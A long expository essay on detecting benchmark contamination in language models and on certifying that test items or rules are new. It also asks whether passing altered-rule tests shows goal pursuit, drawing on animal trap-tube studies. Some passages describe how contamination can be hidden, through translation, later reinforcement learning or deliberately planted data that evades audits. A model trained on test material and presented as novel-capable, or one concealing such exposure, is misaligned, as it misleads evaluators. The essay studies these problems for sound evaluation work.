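Testers can also add a canary string, a long random code, to the test files in advance so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training. If a model can complete the code from its first half, it must have trained on something that contained it, though that might have been only a discussion of the test. A model that can't complete the code may still have trained on a copy of the test that left the code out.

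*DyePack*, by Cheng, Wang and colleagues, adds marked questions with randomly chosen target answers to the test file. A model that trained on the file should tend to give those answers when it sees the markers. With five markers and ten equally likely targets for each, a model that hasn't trained on the file has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching all five. The tester needs only the model's answers and can calculate the false-alarm rate exactly. But this method can't help with a test that is already public, and it can't detect a model that learned the altered rule from an article about the test.

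### How often do the checks work?

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three statistical methods on 25 models and checked the results against known training data. Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct, counting inconclusive results as failures.

The most successful method, LLM Dataset Inference, compares the suspect questions with unseen questions of the same kind. It was right in 28 of 32 cases on Pythia models, whose training data are open. On the three OLMo 2 models, it correctly detected training on questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But it also gave false positives for all three on the training questions of two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that these questions differ in style or difficulty from the test questions used as the reference. The method also missed every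 medical model's training on MedQA-USMLE, a set of medical exam questions.

The second method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, uses another language model to generate reference texts. On the Pythia models, it was right in 12 of 32 cases, while always reporting no contamination would have been right in 16. When the generating model was trained on far more data, the method was right in 23 cases. This suggests that an ordinary benchmark is too small for the method to work well.

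The third method, CoDeC, tests whether seeing other questions from the same dataset makes the model more confident. These questions should help less if the model has already trained on the dataset. CoDeC reported contamination in all 32 Pythia cases but was wrong in half of them, because it couldn't distinguish the part of a dataset that a model had trained on from a similar part that it hadn't. This error may matter less to a tester worried about stored templates, since training on one part of a benchmark can also help with the rest.

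Reasoning models are harder to check. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model on half of the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers. They then tested how well ten detection methods could separate the seen questions from the unseen ones. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random seen question a higher contamination score than a random unseen one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing.

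Five of the methods averaged 56% or less from the start. The best, which used a reference model, scored 89.1%, and three likelihood methods averaged 73.4%. After a round of reinforcement learning without the contaminated questions, the best method fell to 80.1% and the three likelihood methods to 58.3%. Such training is a normal part of making a reasoning model, so evidence of contamination can fade without anyone trying to hide it.

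Before reinforcement learning, contamination had raised the model's average accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. Most of that advantage remained afterwards, when the contaminated model scored 5.0 points higher than an uncontaminated model that had gone through the same reinforcement learning.

In a second experiment, the contamination came at the end of a reasoning model's training, and almost every detection method did about as well as guessing. The model had become more confident on both seen and unseen questions. Methods that look for a difference between the two groups fail when the effect spreads to both, but this failure doesn't make the model's scores more trustworthy.

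Translation can also hide contamination. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four models on Arabic translations of MMLU test questions, then tested them on the English originals.

| Model | English accuracy without the translations (%) | With all the translations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3 | 58.1 |
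| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0 | 28.4 |

All four models improved, but guessing gives about 25%, so Gemma's gain may mean little. Including the translations also gave the models more training examples, and practice with multiple-choice questions could explain some of the improvement. On English MMLU, a likelihood method never did better than chance, and the hidden-option check gave a strong signal only for Llama. On XQuAD, a reading test, the translations helped some models and hurt others.

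Abbas and colleagues propose checking whether a model gives the same answers in English, Arabic and French. Agreement rose from 9.0% to 79.9% for Qwen after it trained on half of the translations, but changed only modestly for Mistral, which had the largest gain in accuracy. A model may also give the same answers because it understands all three languages, so they treat agreement as a warning sign of contamination, not proof.

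### When the exposure is to a rule

A translated question corresponds to one item in the test, but a model can also learn a rule from texts unrelated to the test. ThonPy numbers positions from 1, as do the real programming languages R, MATLAB and Lua. Even if a model's training data contain no ThonPy programs, they therefore probably include code that follows its central rule, and no search for copies of the test would reveal this.

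ARC Prize found signs of exposure at this level in Gemini 3 Deep Think. In its earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Language models receive the grids as numbers, each standing for a colour. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), Gemini's reasoning mentioned "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours for those numbers, although the prompt had not mentioned colours or named the test.

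A model that knew the ten colours but matched them to the ten digits at random would get both of these right one time in 90. The more likely explanation is that Gemini had trained on a good deal of ARC material. That material need not have included the private puzzles, because ARC Prize publishes others in the same format. ARC Prize believes the two sets are similar enough that knowing the public puzzles would help a model with the private ones. ARC Prize (2025) could not tell whether the exposure was incidental or intentional, or how much it had helped.

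Written reasoning can also reveal which familiar rules a model is using. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two models repeatedly explained unfamiliar game mechanics by comparing them with Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and other known games. These comparisons don't show that the models had seen the new games before. ARC Prize lists the comparisons among the reasons the models failed.

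A tester can ask a model about a variant in a separate conversation from the test, without giving the rule away. If the model answers that ThonPy numbers positions from 1, its training data probably included a description of the language, whereas "a variant of Python" could be a guess from the name. The no-observation condition in *SciGame* uses the same idea. A model that answers that it doesn't know a variant may still have been trained on it, because a model can't reliably list its training data.

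Comparing performance on common and rare variants gives a different kind of evidence, as it did with GPT-4 in bases 8 and 9. A tester could do the same with ThonPy by inventing a similar language that numbers positions from 3. If a model did far better in ThonPy, practice with counting from 1 would be a likely reason. If it did equally well in both, a routine specific to counting from 1 couldn't explain the result, but the model might still have learned a general way to handle any starting number, perhaps from other altered-rule tests.

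Testers can search open corpora to help identify which variants are common. Closed corpora probably overlap with open ones, since developers of both collect text from the public web. If an open corpus contains many base-8 sums and few base-9 sums, a closed one may well have the same imbalance. Searching a corpus is more direct than counting tagged repositories, as Sharma and Chopra did for rare programming languages.

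Even if the search finds nothing, a closed corpus may still contain the rule, because developers may train on licensed books, private code, conversations with users or text written by other models. The search can also miss pages that contain the rule, since a page may call base 9 "nonary" or show a table of sums without naming the base. A tester who needs firmer evidence can run the altered-rule test on a model whose corpus is open, such as OLMo. That would show whether the model succeeds only on variants that appear in its training data, though a larger closed model might behave differently.

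### Positive and negative findings

Suppose a check detects 40% of contaminated models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and the tester initially puts the probability of contamination at 50%. By Bayes' rule, a positive result multiplies the odds of contamination by 0.40/0.01, or 40, and raises the probability to about 98%. A negative result multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.99, or about 0.61, and lowers the probability to about 38%. The check can therefore provide strong evidence that a model is contaminated but only weak evidence that it is clean.

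A positive result is this strong only if false alarms are rare. The false-alarm rates of the order test and *DyePack* follow from their design, as long as the order or the planted answers were random. LLM Dataset Inference has no guaranteed false-alarm rate when its reference questions differ from the suspect ones, as its mistakes on MMLU and DROP showed. Even a reliable positive result establishes only that the model was exposed, so the tester still has to find out how much the model's score depends on that exposure.

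Negative results are weakest as evidence that a model has not learned a rule. A tester may rule out exact copies of the test, but the model could have learned the rule in another language, in computer code or under a different name. Zarzecki and colleagues inferred that Google's Gemma 3 models had probably not trained on the GSM8K training questions, partly because a method called LLM Dataset Inference did not flag those questions. The same method had missed known training on medical questions in all seven models they checked. Even if their inference is right, the Gemma models may have trained on other school mathematics problems.

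Because of this uncertainty, Angulo and colleagues let evaluators record "unknown" for each kind of contamination and give a reason: an outsider can't find out, nobody has checked, or someone knows but won't say. Evaluators often need the developer's help to check for direct, derivative and temporal contamination. They can investigate the other two kinds themselves by comparing original items with rewritten ones and by reviewing what an agent did during the test.

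Current reports contain little of this information. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders look for it in documents that included system cards, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. Only 5% of the 38 documents in the final count fully reported how the evaluators had dealt with direct contamination, and none addressed all five kinds of contamination. The coders often disagreed about how to classify what they read, so the percentages are approximate.

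## Can anyone certify that a test is new to a model?

A tester can show that a specific item is almost certainly absent from a model's training data, even if the developer keeps those data secret. The tester only has to draw the item at random from a large set of possible items and know roughly how large the training corpus is. No comparable method can show that a kind of rule is new to a model, because the model can learn to handle a rule from material unrelated to the test.

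### A bound from random draws

Suppose a tester picks one of *M* possible items after the model's training has ended, with each item equally likely. If the training corpus contains *N* items, the chance that it includes the one picked is at most *N*/*M*.

The alphabet has 26! possible orders, or about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A corpus of 10<sup>13</sup> characters has at most 10<sup>13</sup> places where a shuffled alphabet could start. The chance that it contains the alphabet the tester drew is at most 10<sup>13</sup>/(4 × 10<sup>26</sup>), or about 2.5 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. If the test uses 1,000 separately drawn alphabets, the chance that the corpus contains any of them is at most 2.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup>.

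The bound is useless when there are few possible items. Base 9 has 72 two-digit numbers, so there are only 5,184 ordered pairs to add, and a large corpus could contain all of those sums.

The tester also has to draw the alphabet at random, using a seed much longer than 32 bits. A program that starts from a 32-bit seed can produce at most 4.3 billion different alphabets, however many orders are possible. That is far below 10<sup>13</sup>, so the bound no longer guarantees anything, and a developer could have trained on every alphabet the program can make.

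Release dates give weaker assurance that a test is new. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The challenge was presumably new to the model, but the game is a sequel, and players had been writing about the original for years.

### Solutions that carry over

A model doesn't need to have seen a particular alphabet order to use it, because the prompt lists the letters, and a routine that finds a letter in the list and reads off the next one works for all 26! orders. The idea of testing models this way has also been in print since at least 2024, when Webb and colleagues replied to their critics.

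If each solution in the corpus solves *g* of the possible items, the corpus covers up to *Ng* of them and the bound rises to *Ng*/*M*, as if there were only *M*/*g* possible items. For a routine that handles every alphabet, *g* equals *M*, so the effective number of items is 1 and the bound gives no protection.

The tester usually can't calculate *g*, because it depends on how the model solves the problem. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes disguised versions of simple games such as tic-tac-toe, which keep the game's structure but use different words for the positions and moves. Models often worked out from the rules which game they were playing, and the disguises made little overall difference to their results. Once a model has recognized the game, it may be using memorized positions or strategies, so a hundred disguised versions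 of the same game might count as only one test item.

Counting distinct rules is better than counting items, but it isn't enough to certify that a test is new to a model. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) built 360 games from Wikipedia descriptions and removed regional variants with identical mechanics. No two of the games have the same possible states, actions or payoffs. But the same strategy can still work for two games that differ in all these respects, for example when only the size of the board changes. The games also aren't necessarily new to a model, since Wikipedia describes all 360.

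*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) uses 20 families of previously unpublished games in its main test, but rightly warns that the models already know some of the ideas in them, such as path finding and parity.

### Counting combinations of skills

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) applied a counting argument to combinations of familiar skills. It asked models to write a few sentences on a random topic that illustrated *k* randomly chosen skills, such as metaphor or red herring. With 101 skills, 100 topics and *k* set to 5, there are about 7.9 billion possible prompts.

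Yu and colleagues then estimated how many of these combinations a model could have met in training. Let *p<sub>s</sub>* be the average share of short texts that show a given skill, *p<sub>t</sub>* the average share on a given topic, and *L* the number of texts in the corpus. If skills and topics occur independently, the average combination of *k* skills and one topic appears at most *p<sub>s</sub><sup>k</sup>p<sub>t</sub>L* times. After removing the 17 most common skills, they estimated that *p<sub>s</sub>* is at most 0.0144, *p<sub>t</sub>* at most 0.0022, and *L* at most 5 × 10<sup>10</sup>.

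The last column below assumes the worst case, in which GPT-4 succeeded on every combination that the corpus contained.

| Skills combined | Average appearances in the corpus, at most | Prompts on which GPT-4 earned full marks | Share of successes that must be new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 48% | No guarantee |
| 5 | 0.07 | 12% | About 42% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 8% | About 99% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that more than a third of GPT-4's successes with five skills used combinations absent from its training data. This claim is fragile. They checked independence only for pairs of skills, and writers who use one rhetorical device may well use others. If each of the ten pairs among five skills occurred together 6% more often than chance, and these effects multiplied, the estimated share of combinations in the training data would rise from 7% to 12%. That would match GPT-4's success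 rate, and the guarantee would disappear. GPT-4's corpus is also not public, so they used the public dataset RedPajama in its place. A corpus ten times larger would also remove the guarantee. The 12% success rate comes from at most 100 combinations, with three attempts at each.

The result for six skills is much more robust. It would still hold if the corpus were ten times larger, and each pair of skills would have to occur together about a third more often than chance to remove the guarantee.

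Even so, the guarantee covers only combinations. Each skill has a Wikipedia entry or listing, and a model might fit a stock phrase for each skill to the topic. About 520 random prompts would be enough, on average, to reveal all 100 topics, and fewer would reveal the skills. In preliminary tests, Yu and colleagues found that training on such a collection could raise scores somewhat, so they published only a tenth of their lists. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) trains models on combinations of some skills and tests them on other skills, which are new relative to this extra training but not to the original corpus.

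### Novelty relative to what a system already has

As with the chest in NovelGym, whether something counts as new depends on the agent. François Chollet proposed a way to measure this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which also introduced the first ARC puzzles. He argues that high skill is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its priors (what it starts with) and its experience into skill at tasks that they don't fully prepare it for.

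His measure uses algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity *H*(*s*) of a string *s* is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. *H*(*s*|*t*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *s* when it has *t* as an input. Chollet defines the generalization difficulty of a task as

*H*(test solution | training solution) / *H*(test solution).

The test solution is the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and the training solution is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. If the training solution already works on the test, the difficulty is zero. A second, "developer-aware" version also takes the system's initial state as an input, to account for anything its developers built in.

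Suppose the shortest program that solves the one-way gate levels is 1,000 bits long, and 300 bits are enough to produce it from the shortest solution to the wall levels. The difficulty is then 300/1,000, or 0.3. If the system also started with a search routine that accepts any list of legal moves, 20 bits might be enough, and the developer-aware difficulty would be 0.02. In Chollet's formula, each task contributes roughly the system's skill at the task times the task's difficulty, divided by the sum of priors and experience. A system therefore earns little credit for handling a rule that its developers had prepared it for.

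No program can compute algorithmic complexity for every string. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) gives a short proof by contradiction. For example, suppose such a program were 10,000 bits long. Someone could then write a slightly longer program that goes through all strings in order, calculates the complexity of each, and prints the first with a complexity of at least a million bits. A program of little more than 10,000 bits would then print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print.

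A tester can approach the true value from above by running all programs for longer and longer and keeping the shortest one that has produced the string so far, as *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) explains. The estimate eventually reaches the true value, but there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running. Finding a short way to turn the wall solution into a gate solution therefore shows that the gate required little that was new, but failing to find one does not show that none exists.

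Chollet therefore suggests using a computable approximation of complexity, and he lists ARC's lack of a generalization measure as one of its weaknesses. He hoped to estimate a puzzle's difficulty from how well people did on it. Outsiders also don't have access to a closed model's initial state, so they couldn't apply the developer-aware formula even if they could calculate complexity.

### The argument against certification

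The case against certifying a rule as new from a model's behaviour has three premises.

1. A rule is new to a model only if its training did not supply a ready-made way to handle that rule.
2. A model whose training supplied one and a model that worked out the solution could give the same answers.
3. An outside tester has nothing to go on except the model's answers.

If all three are true, no outside tester can certify that a rule is new.

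The first premise depends on what counts as ready-made. For the one-way gate, it could mean a program for that exact gate, practice with any cell that restricts entry, or a general habit of reading rules and searching for a route. On the narrowest reading, changing one number makes a rule new, while on the broadest, hardly any rule that a prompt can express is new, because the model must already understand the words. Anyone who claims that a rule is new therefore has to say at what level. For Learn2Play Bench, Li and colleagues set out to write hidden rules that no existing game contains. That claim is about published games, and designers can check it only against the games they know.

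The second premise is true, but testers rarely need certainty, and a model's behaviour can provide evidence that a test is new to it. A model that starts badly and improves with practice probably didn't begin with a solution ready to use. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) reports this kind of improvement in WARC, a model that learns to predict what will happen in unfamiliar games. After 10 to 19 examples of a mechanic, its accuracy in situations it hadn't yet met had risen to about 80% for key presses and 70% for clicks. Its mistakes also suggest that it was learning as it went. Once it had learned how an object moves, it predicted that the object would pass through the first wall in its way.

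Still, a model might have already known several possible mechanics and needed the examples only to identify the right one. Poor performance can also have other explanations. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that models made more illegal moves in positions chosen to be unlike those in their training data. This suggests a failure to generalise, since the rules of chess are the same in every position, but the study could not guarantee which positions were absent from the training data.

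The third premise is false when the tester draws the rule itself at random. For example, a grid might have cells of 20 colours, each with its own list of directions from which the agent may enter. With four directions, there are 2<sup>80</sup> possible sets of rules, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If the tester draws one after training, the chance that a corpus of 10<sup>13</sup> items contains it is less than 1 in 100 billion. The tester can all but certify that the exact rules are new without looking at the model's answers. This doesn't show that the kind of rule is new, since a single planner that accepts a list of permitted directions could handle every set.

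Access to the training data would also remove the third premise. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) searched eight popular training corpora for phrases and concepts from the prompts and answers of its invented-language tasks. Such a search can still miss a rule that appears under another name, such as "nonary" for base 9.

When researchers know the whole training set, they can also report how closely the test resembles it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) does this for a test on the structures of 1,000 materials. Of these, 72.3% belong to chemical systems absent from training. Among the remaining 277, one has the same pattern of proportions between its elements as a training material, and 11 share a unit cell (the repeating block of a crystal) with one. These figures are more useful than a yes or no on whether the test is new. However,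 they cover only the training that the researchers added to models that had already learned from other data.

A full audit would have to include those earlier data, any text written by other models, and every environment used for reinforcement learning. It could establish that a named rule and a list of closely related rules were absent. The argument therefore fails for exact items and exact rules, but it holds for kinds of rule when outsiders can observe only the model's behaviour. Even with a full audit, the auditor would still have to judge whether other material was similar enough to have taught the model a ready-made method.

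### How a test loses its novelty

Developers can train models on a test once it is published. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3, trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, scored 75.7% on the semi-private ones, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Even if all the semi-private puzzles were new to o3, it had already trained on puzzles with the same format and many of the same underlying ideas.

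The same difficulty applies to the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after these games were public. The study hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers from the models, but a model might still recognise a game from how it looks or behaves. The paper therefore limits its claims to the public set.

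*Schema* (2026) lists another 55 semi-private and 55 fully private games. *ARC-AGI-3* deliberately makes the private games harder than the public ones and different in kind. This makes the public games less useful as practice, but it also means a lower private score doesn't show that a developer tuned its model to the public games.

*Continual-ARC* (2026) deals with this by matching difficulty. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 28 new games, and the researchers kept 25 on which another model, Kimi, solved 28% of the levels, the same share as on the public games. If an agent learns clearly less on these private games, they will take that as a sign that it was tuned to the public ones. Yet several of the new games are versions of well-known puzzles. A model that writes a test draws on what it learned in training, and another model may have learned much the same things. Claude Opus 5.5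 solved all 112 new levels it played.

Repeated testing also makes a test less novel, even if the items stay secret, because developers can keep whatever changes raise the score. In ARC Prize's 2025 competition, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, about ten each. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a fully private set of 120 puzzles for the final scoring, which limits how far a team can adjust its system to them. Even without such adjustment, luck can inflate the best score. If 100 versions of an agent each had a 20% chance of solving each of 120 puzzles, the best would score around 29%.

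The most thorough way to make rule changes familiar to a model is to train it on a program that generates many of them. *RLVE* (2025) trains language models by reinforcement learning on a large collection of generated environments, whose difficulty adapts to the model. It reports that training on more environments also improves performance on environments entirely absent from training, and notes that an earlier study did not ensure that its test environments were absent. *PlayTrain* also trains game-playing agents on its generated variants, some of which have new maps that call for different strategies.

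If a developer trained a model on sums in every base from 2 to 36, base 9 would no longer be an altered rule for that model. New base-9 sums would test only whether it can apply a familiar rule to new inputs. To test whether it can adapt to a new rule, the tester would have to find a change the training data didn't cover, such as a negative base, where carrying works differently.

A generator with a vast number of possible outputs gives the best guarantee that a test item is new, but anyone who works out how it operates can practise on unlimited similar items. Chollet warned about this in 2019 and recommended tests for which nobody can produce new practice data at will. Most of the original ARC puzzles were made by hand for that reason.

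### Recall or adaptation after thousands of rule changes

A system trained on thousands of rule changes may do well on the next one, but whether this is recall or adaptive problem solving is debatable. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) provide unusually clear evidence in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, because they wrote the entire training corpus themselves.

In the puzzles, two tools lie beside each obstacle, such as a key and a hammer beside a locked chest. Normally, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. If the rule has changed, only the hammer works. A failed key may therefore mean bad luck or a new rule. If the rule has changed for 5% of chests, the probability that it has changed for this one after the key fails twice is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²), or 57%.

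Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models on 9 million games by a player that switched tools with exactly this probability. After two failures, the models gave the hammer a probability of 56%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 77%, since switching is the better choice by then. After one failure, when trying the key again is better, it lowered the hammer's probability from 22% to 10%.

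The researchers then made timely switching rare in the corpus and repeated the reinforcement learning. Of 210 runs, 138 did not learn to switch for any of the nine rules tested, and 53 learned to switch for all nine. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its tendency to switch on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points.

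The strongest argument for recall is that the model had stored one routine, "after the default fails, try the other tool". This routine fits every change, because all the changes have the same form, and it was in the corpus from the start. When the switch made up at most 1 in 232 decisions in the corpus, none of 90 runs learned it with the usual amount of training, because the models almost never tried it and so were rarely rewarded for it. At 1 in 232, 15 of 20 runs did learn it with four to eight times as much training.

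Results from chess are another reason to suspect that a good score reflects stored patterns. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained a 25-million-parameter model only on positions and their best moves, and it beat a 3-billion-parameter chess model on 600 checkmate puzzles. Tang argues that pattern matching largely explains the high scores of such models. Training on sufficiently varied rule changes could likewise teach a model a pattern for most changes that a tester would think of.

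The strongest argument that the models adapted is that their responses depended on evidence from the current game. They switched sooner for rules that changed more often, and they used the same routine on an obstacle where they had never practised switching. Anyone who copes well with change has learned general methods for doing so. A mechanic who fixes an unfamiliar engine by testing one part at a time is solving a new problem, even though she learned that method on other engines.

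Both descriptions can be correct. The trained model adapts to a particular chest whose rule has changed, but it does so by recalling a method that fits one family of changes. The study doesn't test other kinds of change, such as a chest that opens only if the agent uses both tools in order, so its results support only a claim about new rules within that family.

### What a tester can responsibly state

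A tester can make a limited claim that items or exact rules are new to a model, provided that the developer has no access to the items before the test. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compares five ways of running a private test, which differ in whom everyone else has to trust. The times, where Rajore and colleagues measured them, are for one item on Llama 2 7B.

| Arrangement | What outsiders must trust | Time per item |
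|---|---|---|
| The tester sends items to the developer's model | The developer, not to train on the items | Not measured |
| The tester runs an openly available model | The tester, to report the results honestly | Not measured |
| A third party runs the model on the items | The third party, to keep both secret | 0.053 s |
| Sealed hardware runs the model on the items | The hardware's protections | 0.054 s |
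| Both sides compute on encrypted data | The cryptography, and both sides to follow the procedure | 12.3 s |

Sealed hardware adds almost no time, but the developer has to agree to it. Otherwise, a tester of a closed model must usually send the test items to the developer. The items are then safe for only one use, because the developer's next model could be trained on them.

Keeping a test secret makes its quality harder to check. Rajore and colleagues suggest a cryptographic commitment, in which the tester publishes a code for each item that hides its content but prevents later changes. An auditor can then ask the tester to open a random sample. If only 95% of the items were sound, the chance that 100 random checks would all come out clean is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. The tester must also prove that the test uses the committed items, and sealed hardware makes this easier.

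For an altered-rule test, the tester could commit to the generator before the model is final and take the random seed from a public source afterwards. This would prevent the developer from training on the items and the tester from choosing items that suit a conclusion. The tester still wouldn't know whether the developer had trained the model on items from a similar generator, and contamination checks can't settle that either. *CleanScore* (2026) reports that its audit method missed deliberately planted contamination that raised scores by 49 percentage points.

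A responsible report on a shuffled-alphabet test might therefore state that the tester drew 1,000 alphabets after training ended, and that the chance that any of them appears in a corpus of 10<sup>13</sup> characters is at most 2.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. It would also state that problems of this kind have been public for years, give the number of earlier attempts on the test, and name everyone who had access to the items. It would say that it is unknown whether the developer had trained the model on other shuffled alphabets or on a program that makes them.

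## Does passing an altered-rule test show that a system pursues a goal?

If an agent reaches the same cell whether it has to go round a wall, fetch a key or wait for a block to slide away, it seems to be trying to get there. This impression agrees with an old criterion in psychology, that a creature has a goal if it reaches the same end by varying means. In 1890 William James illustrated the idea by comparing iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. With a card in the way, the filings press against it and stay there, but Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, soon finds a way over or around it.

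Reaching the same end in several ways is weaker evidence of a goal in trained systems, because they may have stored many routes in advance. An agent that has stored one detour for each kind of obstacle will also reach the target cell in several ways. A new detour is better evidence, but outsiders can rarely establish that a kind of obstacle is new to a model whose training data isn't public.

A system can work out a new route without pursuing a goal. Car navigation software does this whenever a road closes, for any address the driver enters. An agent pursues a goal, in the sense used here, only if it acts as it does because it expects a certain outcome, and would act differently if it stopped expecting or valuing that outcome.

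### Three agents and one blocked path

Suppose the goal cell on the grid contains food. One agent repeats stored detours, another is a general planner that finds a route to whichever cell its instructions name, and a third pursues the food itself.

| Change | Stored detours | Planner following instructions | Agent pursuing the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar wall blocks the route | Arrives | Arrives | Arrives |
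| A one-way gate, described to the agent, changes the rules | Usually fails | Arrives by a new route | Arrives by a new route |
| The food moves, and the instructions name its new cell | Goes to the old cell | Goes to the new cell | Goes to the new cell |
| The food moves in plain sight, but the instructions still name the old cell | Goes to the old cell | Goes to the old cell | Goes to the new cell |

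Only the last change, moving the food to a new cell, distinguishes the planner from the agent that pursues the food. Even then, the result depends on the wording of the instructions, because a planner told to "go to the food" would also go to the new cell.

Suppose a tester initially assigns a 50% probability to the agent using stored detours, 40% to it being the planner and 10% to it pursuing the food. The gate stops an agent with stored detours 95% of the time and the other two 10% of the time. If the agent gets past the gate, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of stored detours to about 5% and raises the planner to 76% and the pursuit of food to 19%. Passing makes a goal more likely, but only because it makes stored detours less likely. The planner is still four times as likely as the agent that pursues the food, and more gates of this kind wouldn't change that ratio.

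Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar comparison on a small grid. They calculated the probability of each path if an agent were heading for one of the cells, and if it were following a fixed rule with no target. A successful run from the usual start to the usual goal had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. So did a run that headed for the goal's old position after the goal had moved. When the start moved and a memorized path broke down, the probability of the run being goal-directed was 0.0674.

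A memorized path could also have produced the successful run from the usual start, so the value of 0.9999 for that run shows only that the route looked like an efficient way to reach the cell.

### The trap tube and its inverted version

Animal researchers have long faced the same problem. In the trap-tube task, a reward lies inside a horizontal tube with a hole that leads to a small trap. The animal pushes the reward out with a stick. If it inserts the stick at the wrong end, the reward falls into the trap.

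Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994), in *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys*, gave four capuchins 140 trials each. Three never did better than chance. The fourth, Rb, succeeded in 95% of its last 60 trials, but further tests showed that its rule was to put the stick into the end of the tube farther from the reward. This rule always works if the trap is in the middle. When the researchers moved the trap off centre, Rb kept to the rule and succeeded in only 20% of trials.

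Researchers also turned the tube upside down, so that the trap sat harmlessly above the reward. They reasoned that an animal who understood the trap would stop avoiding it. Successful animals often kept avoiding it, and several researchers concluded that these animals had learned a rule about how the trap looked.

Seed, Hanus and Call (2011), in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, explain why the inverted-tube test is largely inconclusive. An animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap, so it has no reason to stop. If it does stop, it may have been relying on a specific visual cue that the inverted tube no longer provides.

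Adult humans also avoid harmless traps. When researchers gave ten university students similar tubes, the students avoided the working traps in all 50 trials where they could. When the traps were upside down and the reward was nearer one end, they still pushed the reward away from the trap in 36 of 40 trials. They usually pushed the reward the shorter way in tubes without traps too, so they may just have been saving effort.

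Another group of 19 students saw pictures of two rakes, one of them beside a hole that couldn't catch the reward. In two versions of the problem, 15 and 16 of the 19 students chose the rake without a hole beside it. They explained that this reduced the risk of losing the reward, so they clearly understood what holes do. An agent that keeps walking around lava after it has become harmless may likewise have understood the change but had no need to act on it.

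### The same cue with the opposite answer

A better test penalizes the old response. *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus* (2006) used a tube with two holes and changed which hole the food had to reach. A black disc could close a hole at the top, so food slid across it, or at the bottom, so food fell in and got stuck.

| Design | Holes in the tube | How the rook gets the food |
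|---|---|---|
| A | One closed at the bottom, one at the top | Pulls it across the hole closed at the top and out of the end |
| B | One closed at the bottom, one open | Pulls it to the open hole, where it falls out |
| C | One closed at the top, one open; both ends of the tube blocked | Pulls it to the open hole |
| D | One closed at the top, one open; tube resting on a shelf | Pulls it across the hole closed at the top and out of the end |

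Seven of the eight rooks learned to solve their first design, A or B, in 30 to 140 trials, and then solved the other immediately. They could have solved both by avoiding the disc at the bottom. That rule doesn't help in designs C and D. No fixed response to the disc at the top would solve both of these designs either, because the rook has to pull the food away from that disc in C and towards it in D.

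The seven birds had 20 trials with each of these two designs. Six performed at chance on both, but one female solved both. If a pass required 15 correct choices out of 20, a guessing bird would pass both tests about once in 2,300 attempts, so she is unlikely to have succeeded by luck. The researchers considered her result suggestive and thought she might have formed an abstract rule without understanding the forces involved.

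Whether chimpanzees fail a task can depend heavily on the apparatus. When they could move the food with their fingers, all eight that Seed and her colleagues tested learned the basic task, and one also passed designs equivalent to C and D. In *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem* (2009), the researchers concluded that requiring a tool profoundly affected the animals' ability to solve the problem. Tool use was an auxiliary demand, like counting letters in a shuffled alphabet. In a related task, Seed and colleagues report that chimpanzees performed at chance when they chose between two rakes already in position, but 80% raked from the correct side on the first trial when they had a single rake to place themselves.

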